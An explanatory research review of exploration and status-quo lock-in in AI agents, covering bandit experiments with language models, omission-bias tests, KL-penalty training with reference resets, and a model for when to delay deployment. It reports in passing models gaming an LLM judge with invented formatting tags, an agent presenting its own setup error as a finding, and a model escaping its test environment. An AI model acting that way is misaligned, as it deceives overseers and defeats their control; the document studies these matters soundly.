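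Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take. The theorem applies to improvements as well as disasters, since a successful new treatment is also an event that has never happened before. If the best policy requires an action the mentor would never take, the agent will not find that policy and will stay locked into the mentor's habits.

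The agent can still do better than the mentor by choosing more wisely among the mentor's actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to decide between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains over human mentors, because people often miss patterns they could exploit. But in general they guarantee only that the agent will match the mentor, and they give no limit on how long this will take. The calculations are practical only when the agent considers a very simple set of environments.

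Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, which is more likely to defer to its mentor when it expects to learn a lot from it. In a 10-by-10 grid, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It gave the mentor control on about 7% of steps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but when it is not exploring, it could still enter a trap because it wrongly expects a reward there.

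Plaut and colleagues use a stricter measure of success than asymptotic optimality. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, this measure counts the lost reward at every later step. Under asymptotic optimality, the mistake no longer counts against the agent once it is in the trap.

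Their agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and occasionally asks the mentor a question so that it keeps learning. When a situation is too unlike those in which it has asked for help before, it asks again and copies the answer. They proved that over T steps, both the reward the agent loses compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than T. The agent therefore comes to perform almost as well as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

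Progress may be extremely slow. The bounds grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. To halve the bound on the share of steps on which it asks, the agent has to run 16 times as long with one dimension and about 4 million times as long with ten.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks, and must follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. An action that is right in one situation must be nearly right in similar ones. For example, a doctor would usually treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3.1 mm spot, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes could make a fatal mistake. The agent must also observe its whole situation and measure perfectly how similar it is to earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfectly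 detecting unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major unsolved problem, and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

The mentor does not have to be good at the task. But the agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, so it cannot discover that the mentor's policy is poor. If the mentor follows the incumbent policy, the agent is guaranteed to do almost as well as that policy.

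Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) that gives a stronger guarantee, but only for environments with a limited number of situations and an agent that considers a limited number of hypotheses about them. The agent eventually earns the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one, even if the mentor does not know which action is best.

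## How language-model agents explore in experiments

Unlike the agents in those proofs, a language-model agent usually has no explicit rule for choosing actions. It reads a description of its situation, including what it has tried so far, and writes its next choice as text, so researchers have to observe its choices to learn how it explores. They often test it on bandit problems because they know which option is best and can run a standard algorithm for comparison.

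### Choosing between two peers

Suppose the laboratory has two reviewing agents, and a third agent assigns each code change to one of them without knowing which is the better reviewer. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this task in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* An agent passed each arithmetic question to one of two peers. Peer A answered 60% of its questions correctly and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how many questions it had given each peer and how many each had answered correctly. Its prompt also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

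Choi and colleagues ran the task 30 times, for 50 rounds each, with Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model from Alibaba), GPT-4 and GPT-5. They compared the models with UCB, the unconstrained version of Conservative UCB, which also favours options it has tried less. UCB sent most questions to peer A but kept checking peer B. The language models usually settled on one peer, often peer B, within the first few rounds and used it almost exclusively until the end.

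This mistake lost few correct answers, at most five per run on average. It was also hard to avoid, because telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence takes nearly 400 trials of each peer. But Qwen also often gave almost every question to peer A in a version where A was right 10% of the time and B 50%. Ten trials of each would usually have revealed that difference.

A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the best record so far, behaves like this. If it tries each of the original peers once, there is a 20% chance that A fails and B succeeds, and it then stays with B permanently because of the hot stove effect.

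Choi and colleagues also tested whether Qwen could follow a better rule. With two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, Qwen was mostly using the worse one by the end of 50% of runs, the same rate as if it had picked a peer at random and never switched. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula. When a calculator worked out the UCB scores, it fell to zero, and Qwen did almost as well as UCB itself. This suggests that Qwen could use the scores but did not reliably calculate them.

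Settling early also hurt performance in a more realistic task, where ten Qwen agents held different documents and had to consult one another to answer questions. Agents told to balance exploration and exploitation did worse than agents that chose whom to consult at random. In another task, which mixed four models, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions.

### Staying after a failure

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 look for gold on two planets, X and Y. Each model played 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. In one version, both planets paid out 25% of the time. People in an earlier experiment had split their choices 49% to 51%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across participants.

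Under one setting, DeepSeek also chose each planet 50% of the time on average, but in most runs it chose one planet nearly every time, and the standard deviation between runs was 45 points out of a possible 50. Under the least random setting, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of runs, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets after 3% of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

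Staying with one planet did not lower the expected reward in that version, since the planets were equally good. In the other version, X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%. The models chose X in at least 95% of trials under the least random setting and earned close to the 75 rewards that someone who knew X was better would expect. However, they almost always tried X first, so the test did not show whether they would have switched to Y if Y had been better.

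Developers can make a model's output more random by raising its temperature or by letting it draw on less probable words (a setting called top-p). Wang and colleagues tried four combinations of these settings, and most made little difference. With the most random one, Gemini chose the better planet 65% of the time, down from 98%, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50. Invalid answers, which Wang and colleagues blame for the drop, made up only about 2% of answers, too few to explain most of it. Gemini also left a planet after 32% of its successes. The added randomness made it switch more often but didn't direct the extra trials to where it had most to learn.

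To describe the models' strategy, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard model of learning. After a reward r, the estimated value V of the chosen planet changes by

A × (r − V)

where A is the learning rate. For most conditions the fitted rates were between about 0.1 and 0.3. At a rate of 0.1, a failure lowers an estimate of 0.5 only to 0.45. A second parameter, which measures how consistently the learner picks the option it values more, was almost always at the top of its permitted range. Together these suggest slow learning and nearly greedy choice. But the fitted model has no term for simply repeating the last choice, so it could mistake a habit for greed. The language models also had to answer with a single character, which left them no room to reason.

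Language-model agents behave similarly in larger searches. *Failing to Explore* (2026) compares language models with simple search strategies on several interactive tasks. The simple strategies did better on every task, however many attempts the models had. In one task, which was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby.

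### Training that raises rewards and abandons good options

An obvious remedy is to train models on bandit problems. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on problems with five options, then tested them on 64 episodes of 300 rounds each, six times as long as the training episodes.

Average reward can hide occasional very bad episodes, so Chen and colleagues also counted **suffix failures**. An agent has a suffix failure at a given round if it never chooses the best option from that round to the end of the episode. The table shows results for the larger model, with suffix failures measured from round 150.

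| Agent | Average reward per round | Share of rounds on the best option | Episodes with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 5% |
| Model before this training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Model trained on the rewards it earned | 1.01 | 80% | 5% |
| Model trained on worked examples of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 6% |
| Model rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 1.05 | 86% | 9% |

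Training reduced regret but introduced suffix failures. The trained model with the most suffix failures had them in only six of the 64 episodes, compared with three for UCB, so the ranking of the trained models is uncertain. Chen and colleagues also measured greed directly, as the share of rounds in which a model chose the option with the best record. It was 65% for the untrained model and 97% for the model rewarded for matching UCB.

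Matching UCB encourages greed because UCB itself becomes greedy. Late in an episode, it has tried everything enough to choose the best-looking option almost every time, so a model can earn most of the reward by always doing that. The model's written reasoning showed what it had learned instead of UCB. If the agent has tried an option N times by round t, UCB adds the first of these bonuses to the option's average, and the trained model added the second:

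0.5 × √(log t / N)

0.5 × √(log(N + 1) / N)

For an option tried twice, the exploration bonus in the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm grows from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, so UCB eventually tries the option again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37 for as long as it does not choose the option, so a good option that starts badly may never be tried again. Chen and colleagues trained the model without the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that penalty did not cause the model's greedy choices.

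The untrained model in this experiment was also used in Choi and colleagues' delegation task, where it settled quickly. Here, if anything, it explored too much, and it never abandoned the best option. The two tasks differed in the number of options, the kind of reward and the wording of the prompt. The model therefore does not commit early in every task, and a result from one bandit problem may not hold even for another bandit problem.

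### Omission bias

A language model may also favour the status quo because it is biased against acting. **Omission bias** is the tendency to judge harm from inaction more leniently than equal harm from action. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on 13 pairs of short moral dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias in the models.

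*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built from 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model must say whether the friend should kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop the friend. A model that consistently chooses the deer's death will answer yes and then no. A model that answers no both times lets the deer live in one version and die in the other, so it has favoured inaction over any particular outcome.

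Eight models answered no to both versions of a pair in 30% of pairs on average. The rate was 55% for Gemma-3-12B, 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for Gemini-2.0-Flash, but Gemini also favoured action in both versions of 23% of pairs, more than any other model. In each of three model families, the larger model had less omission bias. For Llama-3.1, the smaller model answered no to both versions in 49% of pairs and the larger one in 11%. Among five more models, this rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%.

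These rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues chose pairs on which simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed, and the eight models averaged only 12% on the excluded pairs. Answering "no" also always meant inaction, so the results could reflect either a preference for inaction or a habit of saying no.

The models had to answer immediately in the main test. Lee and colleagues then tried four other instructions:

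| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the reverse default, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

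Reasoning helped when it came before the first answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered "no" may use its reasoning to defend that answer. Even the helpful instructions replaced some omission bias with a bias towards action, and they did not help every model. Stating a principle first raised the smaller Llama model's rate from 49% to 90%.

Warnings about bias can backfire too. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models for a group of biases that included status quo bias (a preference for whatever is already in place), anchoring, sunk costs and neglect of base rates. Prompts meant to counter this group of biases reduced accuracy by 4.4%.

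### Greed, inaction or a sensible stop

It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior why it keeps using its first option. It may be greedy and choose that option because it has the best record so far. It may prefer inaction, in which case it would keep a different option if that were the default. Or it may have stopped exploring for a good reason, because further trials would lose more reward than the information would help it gain. An agent that stops rationally should explore more when it has more rounds left to use what it learns.

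The bandit experiments mostly support greedy choice as the explanation for the agents' behavior. A preference for inaction cannot explain the results, since naming peer A takes as much action as naming peer B and neither is the default. Caution is also unlikely to explain them, because a failed trial loses only one sum or one search for gold.

Rational stopping is harder to rule out because the prompts that Choi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues printed do not say how many rounds there will be, and an agent with only one round left should pick whichever option looks best. But it cannot explain the worst cases. Suppose that peer A has been right twice in 20 attempts and peer B has failed its only attempt. An agent that initially considered every success rate equally likely would now expect A to be right about 14% of the time and B about 33%, so it would switch to B even for a single round.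 A greedy agent would compare the observed success rates, 10% and 0%, and stay with A.

Some agents explore for too long. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes SLEUTH, an agent that answers questions by gathering facts over several steps and ranking possible answers. Without a prompt to commit, it ran out of time in 24.7% of cases, and in 92% of those it had come across the right answer. Prompting it to commit at turn 14 raised its overall score from 49.1% to 53.1%, but prompting it at turn 6 made it answer too soon. The turn-14 prompt did not help a simpler agent that kept no organised notes. A good stopping point depends on what the agent has learned, and SLEUTH had no rule for recognising when it had learned enough.

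The omission experiments are evidence that models prefer inaction, but only in hypothetical dilemmas. Each dilemma specifies both outcomes, so the model has nothing to explore. They do not show that agents keep a poor existing policy because leaving it would require action. To test that, researchers could give an agent a tool that keeps running unless the agent replaces it, then swap which tool is the default and vary the number of rounds the agent is told to expect.

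In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked agents' beliefs and preferred actions as they reasoned about moves in a grid. The agents' preferences sharpened around a point of commitment, and they reported less uncertainty near it, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in preference. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of a failure.

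### Better prompts, newer models and real work

In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models explored considerably better when the prompt told them to maximise reward by finding out which option was best, rather than by choosing the best option. With that prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as standard algorithms when the success rates of two options differed by at least 40 percentage points, but it struggled when they differed by 20. The difference in Choi and colleagues' main task was only 10 percentage points.

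All the models in these bandit experiments are now old, and newer ones explore some unfamiliar settings very well. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. In the same announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

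This is strong evidence that language models can explore. It is weaker evidence about lock-in, because a player in an unsolved game has no adequate option to settle for. Learning from repeated experience may be a separate difficulty. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign that models improved when they played a complex board game repeatedly, although that was before Astra's release.

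Models still commit early in research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six recent models that had done tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to finish their work, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra presented this as an important finding about the models instead of correcting the setup and trying again.

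Greed is only one possible explanation for such behaviour. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and an agent that cannot recognise a better alternative has little reason to look for one. Lack of skill can produce the same result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one researchers had recently published. Using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the published method's improvement. That figure alone does not show whether the agents considered too few ideas or could not develop good ones.

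Bandit tasks therefore help explain how an agent can get stuck, but they cannot predict how often this will happen in real use. They also leave out irreversible actions, so they do not show whether an agent that settles early is careful. A greedy coding agent may keep using a dangerous command because it worked the first time. Where someone can score the results, as with the two code reviewers, the laboratory can have ordinary software decide when to try the neglected reviewer again, rather than rely on the agent's judgement. Choi and colleagues moved this part of the task from Qwen to a calculator.

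## Training that keeps a model close to its predecessor

When a laboratory trains a language model, it decides how far the model may depart from its earlier behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Laboratories commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the new model moves away from a **reference model**, which is the incumbent policy here and usually the version from before this stage of training.

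### The penalty and its ideal solution

Training with the penalty tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the reference model. For each response the new model writes, we divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the reference and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if the new model often writes things that the reference almost never would. The number b sets how heavily training penalizes divergence from the reference.

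Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best model would be if training could set the probability of every response freely. Let p(y) be the reference probability of response y, and r(y) its reward. The best model multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/b), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

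To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and substitute it into the objective. For any model at all, the objective then equals

b × log Z − b × (that model's divergence from q)

The first term is the same for every model. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so q has the highest score.

Suppose a problem has one excellent response, which the reference model writes once in a million attempts. That response earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and b is 0.1. The formula multiplies the probability of the excellent response by exp(10), or about 22,000, and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. After rescaling, the excellent response has a probability of 2.2%.

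The model still fails 98 times in 100, and longer training would not help, because this is already the best balance between reward and penalty. A model that always wrote the excellent response would have a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8. Its reward would be 1 and its penalty 1.38, so it would score worse than a model that had learned nothing.

Suppose the laboratory then makes the trained model the new reference, a step called a reference reset, and repeats the training. The excellent response now starts at 2.2%, and training again multiplies its odds by 22,000, raising its probability to 99.8%.

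| Probability under the original reference | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% | Over 99.9% |

A fixed reference therefore holds back rare good responses, while a moving one can eventually reach them. The laboratory could also weaken the penalty, and the worse the reference is, the weaker the penalty has to be. By Dymetman's formulas, a laboratory that wants 90% correct responses should set b at 0.23 if the reference is right a tenth of the time, but at 0.06 if it is right once in a million attempts.

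This arithmetic leaves out the search for good responses. A laboratory cannot list everything a model might write, so it trains on a sample, and a sample of 10,000 responses has only a 1% chance of including the excellent one. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) describes a lower bound on the number of samples this search needs, which Foster and colleagues proved in 2025. On hard problems, the number must be at least on the order of the largest factor by which the ideal solution raises any response's probability or exp(highest reward/b), whichever is smaller. With b at 0.05, a single round would ideally make the excellent response almost certain, but the bound is then about a million samples. A reset helps a model build on a rare success only after someone or something has produced it.

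The information a model is given can also keep it near its old abilities, as the anchor does. Yuan and Xie used the same learning algorithm to train two versions of a small Qwen model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The version given only its past moves solved 2.5% of puzzles, while the version given the current position solved 76.1%.

### Errors in the reward

Laboratories have a good reason to accept these limits. Many train their language models using a reward model, a second model trained on people's comparisons of paired responses to predict which one they would prefer. Those responses come from an early version of the language model, so the reward model's training data includes few that are very different. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the new model in the region covered by that data. Outside that region, training may find bad responses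 that score well, a problem called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

The formula gives the same result for such a mistake as for a discovery. If the one-in-a-million response is worthless but the reward model wrongly gives it a 1, a fixed reference limits it to 2.2% of responses, and resetting the reference once raises it to 99.8%. Even with the fixed reference, the bad response becomes 22,000 times as common at a divergence of only 0.19, so a small average divergence does not rule out a rare disaster.

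Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how the penalty both helps and hurts. They trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a small language model judged them. All runs also rewarded correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

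| Who scores the answers | Size of trained model (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | With penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

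When a program checked the answers, the penalty for moving away from the predecessor lowered the smaller model's score by 8 percentage points and made little difference to the larger one. When a language model judged the answers, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without the penalty. Models learned to get high scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags instead of giving correct answers. The value of the penalty therefore depends on how far the laboratory can trust its reward.

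The last column shows results for gradient regularisation, which discourages training from settling on a sharp peak, where a slight change to the model would greatly change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits often occur at such peaks because they depend on an odd detail that the judge overrates. The method beat the penalty in all four comparisons without tying the model to its predecessor. But it would not help if the reward were wrong across a broad, flat region.

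### Resetting the reference or weakening the penalty

Training for n rounds, with a reset between consecutive rounds, should give the same result as a single round with b divided by n. In the example, two rounds with b at 0.1 multiply the odds of the excellent response by exp(20), and so does one round with b at 0.05. If resets had no other effect, a laboratory could skip them and choose a smaller b.

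Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and had it label the data for the smaller reward model used in training. This let them track both the score that training was maximising and the true one. With resets, the share of summaries that beat a human-written one rose from 62% to 78% for one model and from 54% to 70% for another. It rose by 8 points for a third and did not improve for a fourth.

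They then compared a run with resets and b at 0.3 with a run that had a fixed reference and b at 0.06. After 1,200 steps, when the two runs' ideal solutions should roughly match, their learned rewards were similar, but the true reward was much higher with resets. No fixed value of b did as well. Keeping the original reference and lowering b in stages, to mimic the effect of the resets, raised the true reward, but not to the level reached with resets.

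The two methods can give different results because the formula describes only the end point of perfect training, which real training does not reach. After each reset, the learned reward rose quickly and levelled off. With further training, the model settled into a flatter region where the reward model made fewer errors. The next reset anchored the model there, so the following round began where the reward was fairly reliable. A weak penalty around the original model does not give this protection, because training can drift towards an error before it reaches that region.

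This explanation fits the measurements, although the supporting mathematics assumes continuous actions rather than text. Resets also don't always work better than a fixed reference. When the same researchers trained models to follow general instructions, the largest model had a win rate of 52.8% with a fixed reference and 49.2% with resets, while the two methods were nearly level for the smaller models.

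### When the penalty stops progress

A fixed reference can also stall a long training run. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, coding, science and logic. As training went on, the penalty could come to dominate the objective, and the updates to the model shrank. Near the end of the first run, the model's scores on separate test problems fell. The team made the current model the new reference, cleared the training software's record of earlier updates, and resumed with the same settings, after which the scores began to rise again.

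After eight runs and about 16,000 hours of processor time, the model had improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to give answers in the requested format. The team also added data, changed the rewards and sampled more responses between runs, so we can't tell from the overall improvement how much the resets contributed. The comparison between the first two runs is cleaner, but the second run had both a new reference and a fresh start for the training software.

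The team had set b at only 0.0001. By the formula, a penalty this small should barely restrain a model whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, since exp(1/b) is exp(10,000). The stall probably came from training rather than from the ideal solution, as the measured divergence sometimes jumped suddenly during training.

Liu and colleagues still kept a small penalty because it helped stop the model from committing early to a narrow set of responses, a problem the trained bandit agents also had. They suggest the penalty is more useful for a model that already reasons well than for one that has only had its initial training on text.

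### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a model can lose its best responses while its average reward is rising. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of attempts it needs to produce an optimal response. Fewer attempts are better, because training can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes.

An invented example shows how coverage can get worse. A model writes the best answer, worth 1, 20% of the time and a decent answer, worth 0.9, 60% of the time. The rest of the time, it writes one of many worthless answers. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an answer in proportion to both its probability and its advantage over the average reward. The decent answer is so common that it gains faster than the best one. If training takes very small steps, the average reward rises throughout, but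 the probability of the best answer falls from 20% to about 11% before recovering. At that low point, the model needs about nine attempts on average to find the best answer, up from five at the start.

Huang and colleagues construct a much worse case. The original model needs at most six attempts to produce the best response, but training raises that number to a level that grows exponentially as the laboratory demands a result closer to the best possible. Once the best response has become that rare, training hardly ever strengthens it, so recovery also takes exponentially many steps. This happens even when the algorithm calculates every update exactly.

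A fixed reference doesn't prevent the collapse. A penalty weak enough to let the model finish near the optimum pulls it back only after coverage has collapsed, while one strong enough to protect coverage keeps the model from getting near the optimum. Resets avoid this problem because the laboratory can use a strong penalty in every round. Each round then makes a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up.

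The guarantee is quite specific. Let C be the original model's coverage and T the number of rounds. If the laboratory solves each round accurately enough, the final model's average reward is within

b × log(2C) / T

of the best possible. With C at 6, b at 1 and 100 rounds, that is 0.025. For at least 79% of prompts, every version of the model along the way also keeps at least half of the original's chance of writing an optimal response.

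The accuracy requirement is demanding. In this case, each round's result must have a divergence of less than about 5 in 100 million from that round's ideal solution. Laboratories often take only one to four update steps per round, which the theory suggests may be too few. The full guarantees, which also limit the computing needed, apply to a simplified model that learns new weights for fixed features. The theory covers single responses, not agents that act over many steps. It also assumes that the reward is correct, so if a laboratory's judge is easily fooled, raising the reward faster may produce nonsense sooner.

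Real models can also lose variety among correct answers. The ideal solution raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which preserves their relative probabilities, but a model may be unable to represent that solution. Dymetman trained a tiny model that could write 27 sequences, nine of them correct, and look back only one symbol. With b at 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on a single correct sequence. Larger values of b preserved more variety but allowed more wrong answers.

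Some successful methods omit the penalty, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, cited by Huang and colleagues, and the recipes for the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, cited by Ackermann and colleagues. These methods are mostly used for tasks where a program can check the answer, so the reward has fewer errors for the model to exploit. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero rely on clipping, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. Nobody has yet proved whether clipping alone preserves coverage. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) takes a middle course, with a constraint that tightens when the model's output deteriorates and loosens when it improves.

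### Saved copies and irreversible choices

A model trained to stay close to a fixed reference model resembles an organisation that is reluctant to leave its current policy. Training penalises departures from the reference, the laboratory learns about unfamiliar responses mainly by letting the model write them, and the same caution blocks both errors and improvements. In one respect the penalty is stricter than the rule for conservative bandits, which limits only lost reward. The penalty applies to any change in behaviour, even one that is plainly better, and it does not relax as evidence accumulates.

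Quasi-option value, the value of keeping choices open while learning more, provides little reason to keep a model close to its predecessor, because a training run that the laboratory can restart removes very few later choices. Laboratories can save copies of a model during training. If a reset reinforces an error, they can reload an earlier copy and lose only the time and computing they spent since then. They can also train one copy with a strong anchor to the predecessor and another with none, then keep the better one.

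A saved copy helps only if someone notices the error. In the mathematics experiment, the judge's scores for the smaller model kept rising after the model's real accuracy had peaked, so a laboratory that tracked only those scores would have kept training after the model was at its best. Reloading an earlier copy also cannot reverse anything a model has done outside its test environment. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed an unreleased model's escape from such an environment.

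## Which features make each error costly

The value of waiting depends on whether information will arrive, whether the pause will end, how much harm current practice does, and whether anyone can undo a deployment. A change in one of these can cancel a change in another, so the model below combines them. It extends the deployment example, in which deploying an agent brings the laboratory 10 at once and later either a gain of 50 or a loss of 60.

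### Four conditions in one model

- L is the chance that useful information arrives without deployment.
- q is the chance that nobody ever lifts the pause. (In the example of the supplier, q had a different meaning.)
- h is the harm that the incumbent policy does during the wait.
- r is the chance that the laboratory can undo a bad deployment in time to avoid the loss of 60.

Waiting was worth 6 without information and 30 with it, which makes 6 + 24L on average. A pause that never ends earns nothing, so this amount counts only with probability 1 − q. The harm comes off whatever remains:

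waiting = (1 − q)(6 + 24L) − h

Deploying at once was worth 16, after subtracting an expected loss of 24. The laboratory avoids that loss if it can undo the deployment:

deploying now = 16 + 24r

The case for waiting is strongest when L is 1 and the other three are 0, which means that information is certain to come, every pause ends, the incumbent policy does no harm, and deployment is permanent. The table changes one condition at a time and shows the point where waiting and deploying are equally good.

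| What changes | Waiting | Deploying now | Deploying is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information may not arrive | 6 + 24L | 16 | L is below about 42% |
| The pause may never end | 30(1 − q) | 16 | q is above about 47% |
| The incumbent policy does harm | 30 − h | 16 | h is above 14 |
| The laboratory may be able to undo the deployment | 30 | 16 + 24r | r is above about 58% |

Each of these limits, on its own, leaves a lot of room for waiting. A laboratory could accept a 30% chance that its pause never ends, because waiting would still be worth 21. It could also keep waiting if deployment had a 30% chance of being reversible, since deploying would be worth only 23.2, compared with 30 for waiting. But if both are true, deploying is worth 23.2 and waiting 21, so deploying becomes the better choice. Someone who checks each condition separately can therefore wrongly conclude that the laboratory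 should wait.

The conditions also affect one another. A longer pause allows more research but also gives people more time to get used to it. Suppose an extra year would raise L from 60% to 90% and q from 10% to 30%. Before counting any harm, the value of waiting would rise from 18.4 to 19.3, so the extra year would be worthwhile only if the incumbent policy did less than about 1 of additional harm in that time.

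For a learning agent, q corresponds to the chance that it never returns to a good option after an unlucky start, and r is zero if a mistake leads into a trap.

### Adding a trial

A trial on a share s of the code changes, if it always shows whether the agent is good, is worth

10s + 30 − 24s(1 − r)

which is the earlier trial formula with the chance of reversal added. Subtracting the value of full deployment leaves (1 − s)(14 − 24r). The trial is therefore better than full deployment whenever r is below about 58%, whatever the size of the trial. Above that, the laboratory can so often undo a mistake that it should not give up the immediate benefit on the rest of its code.

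In the most favourable case for waiting, a trial on a tenth of the code is worth 28.6, so waiting is slightly better. For the trial to be better, the chance of information only has to fall below 94%, or the chance of an endless pause has to rise above 5%. With both q and r at 30%, the trial is worth 29.3, well above either alternative.

Harm from the incumbent policy continues during a trial because the engineers still review the rest of the code, so the laboratory suffers (1 − s)h of the harm. A trial can provide information, but a small one does little to reduce this harm. If the harm is the only departure from the starting case, a trial is never the best choice. The laboratory should wait if h is below 14 and deploy everywhere if h is above 14.

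The trial's value also depends on managers acting on its result. With q and r at 30%, if managers leave a successful agent on its tenth of the code forever three times in ten, the trial is worth only 21.2, less than deploying at once.

### Losses that an average hides

In the model, a small chance of an enormous loss counts the same as a certain, modest loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 lowers the average by 10, and so does giving up the first period's benefit. A laboratory can easily survive without that benefit, but if losing 10,000 means bankruptcy or the deaths of people outside the laboratory, later successes cannot make up for it.

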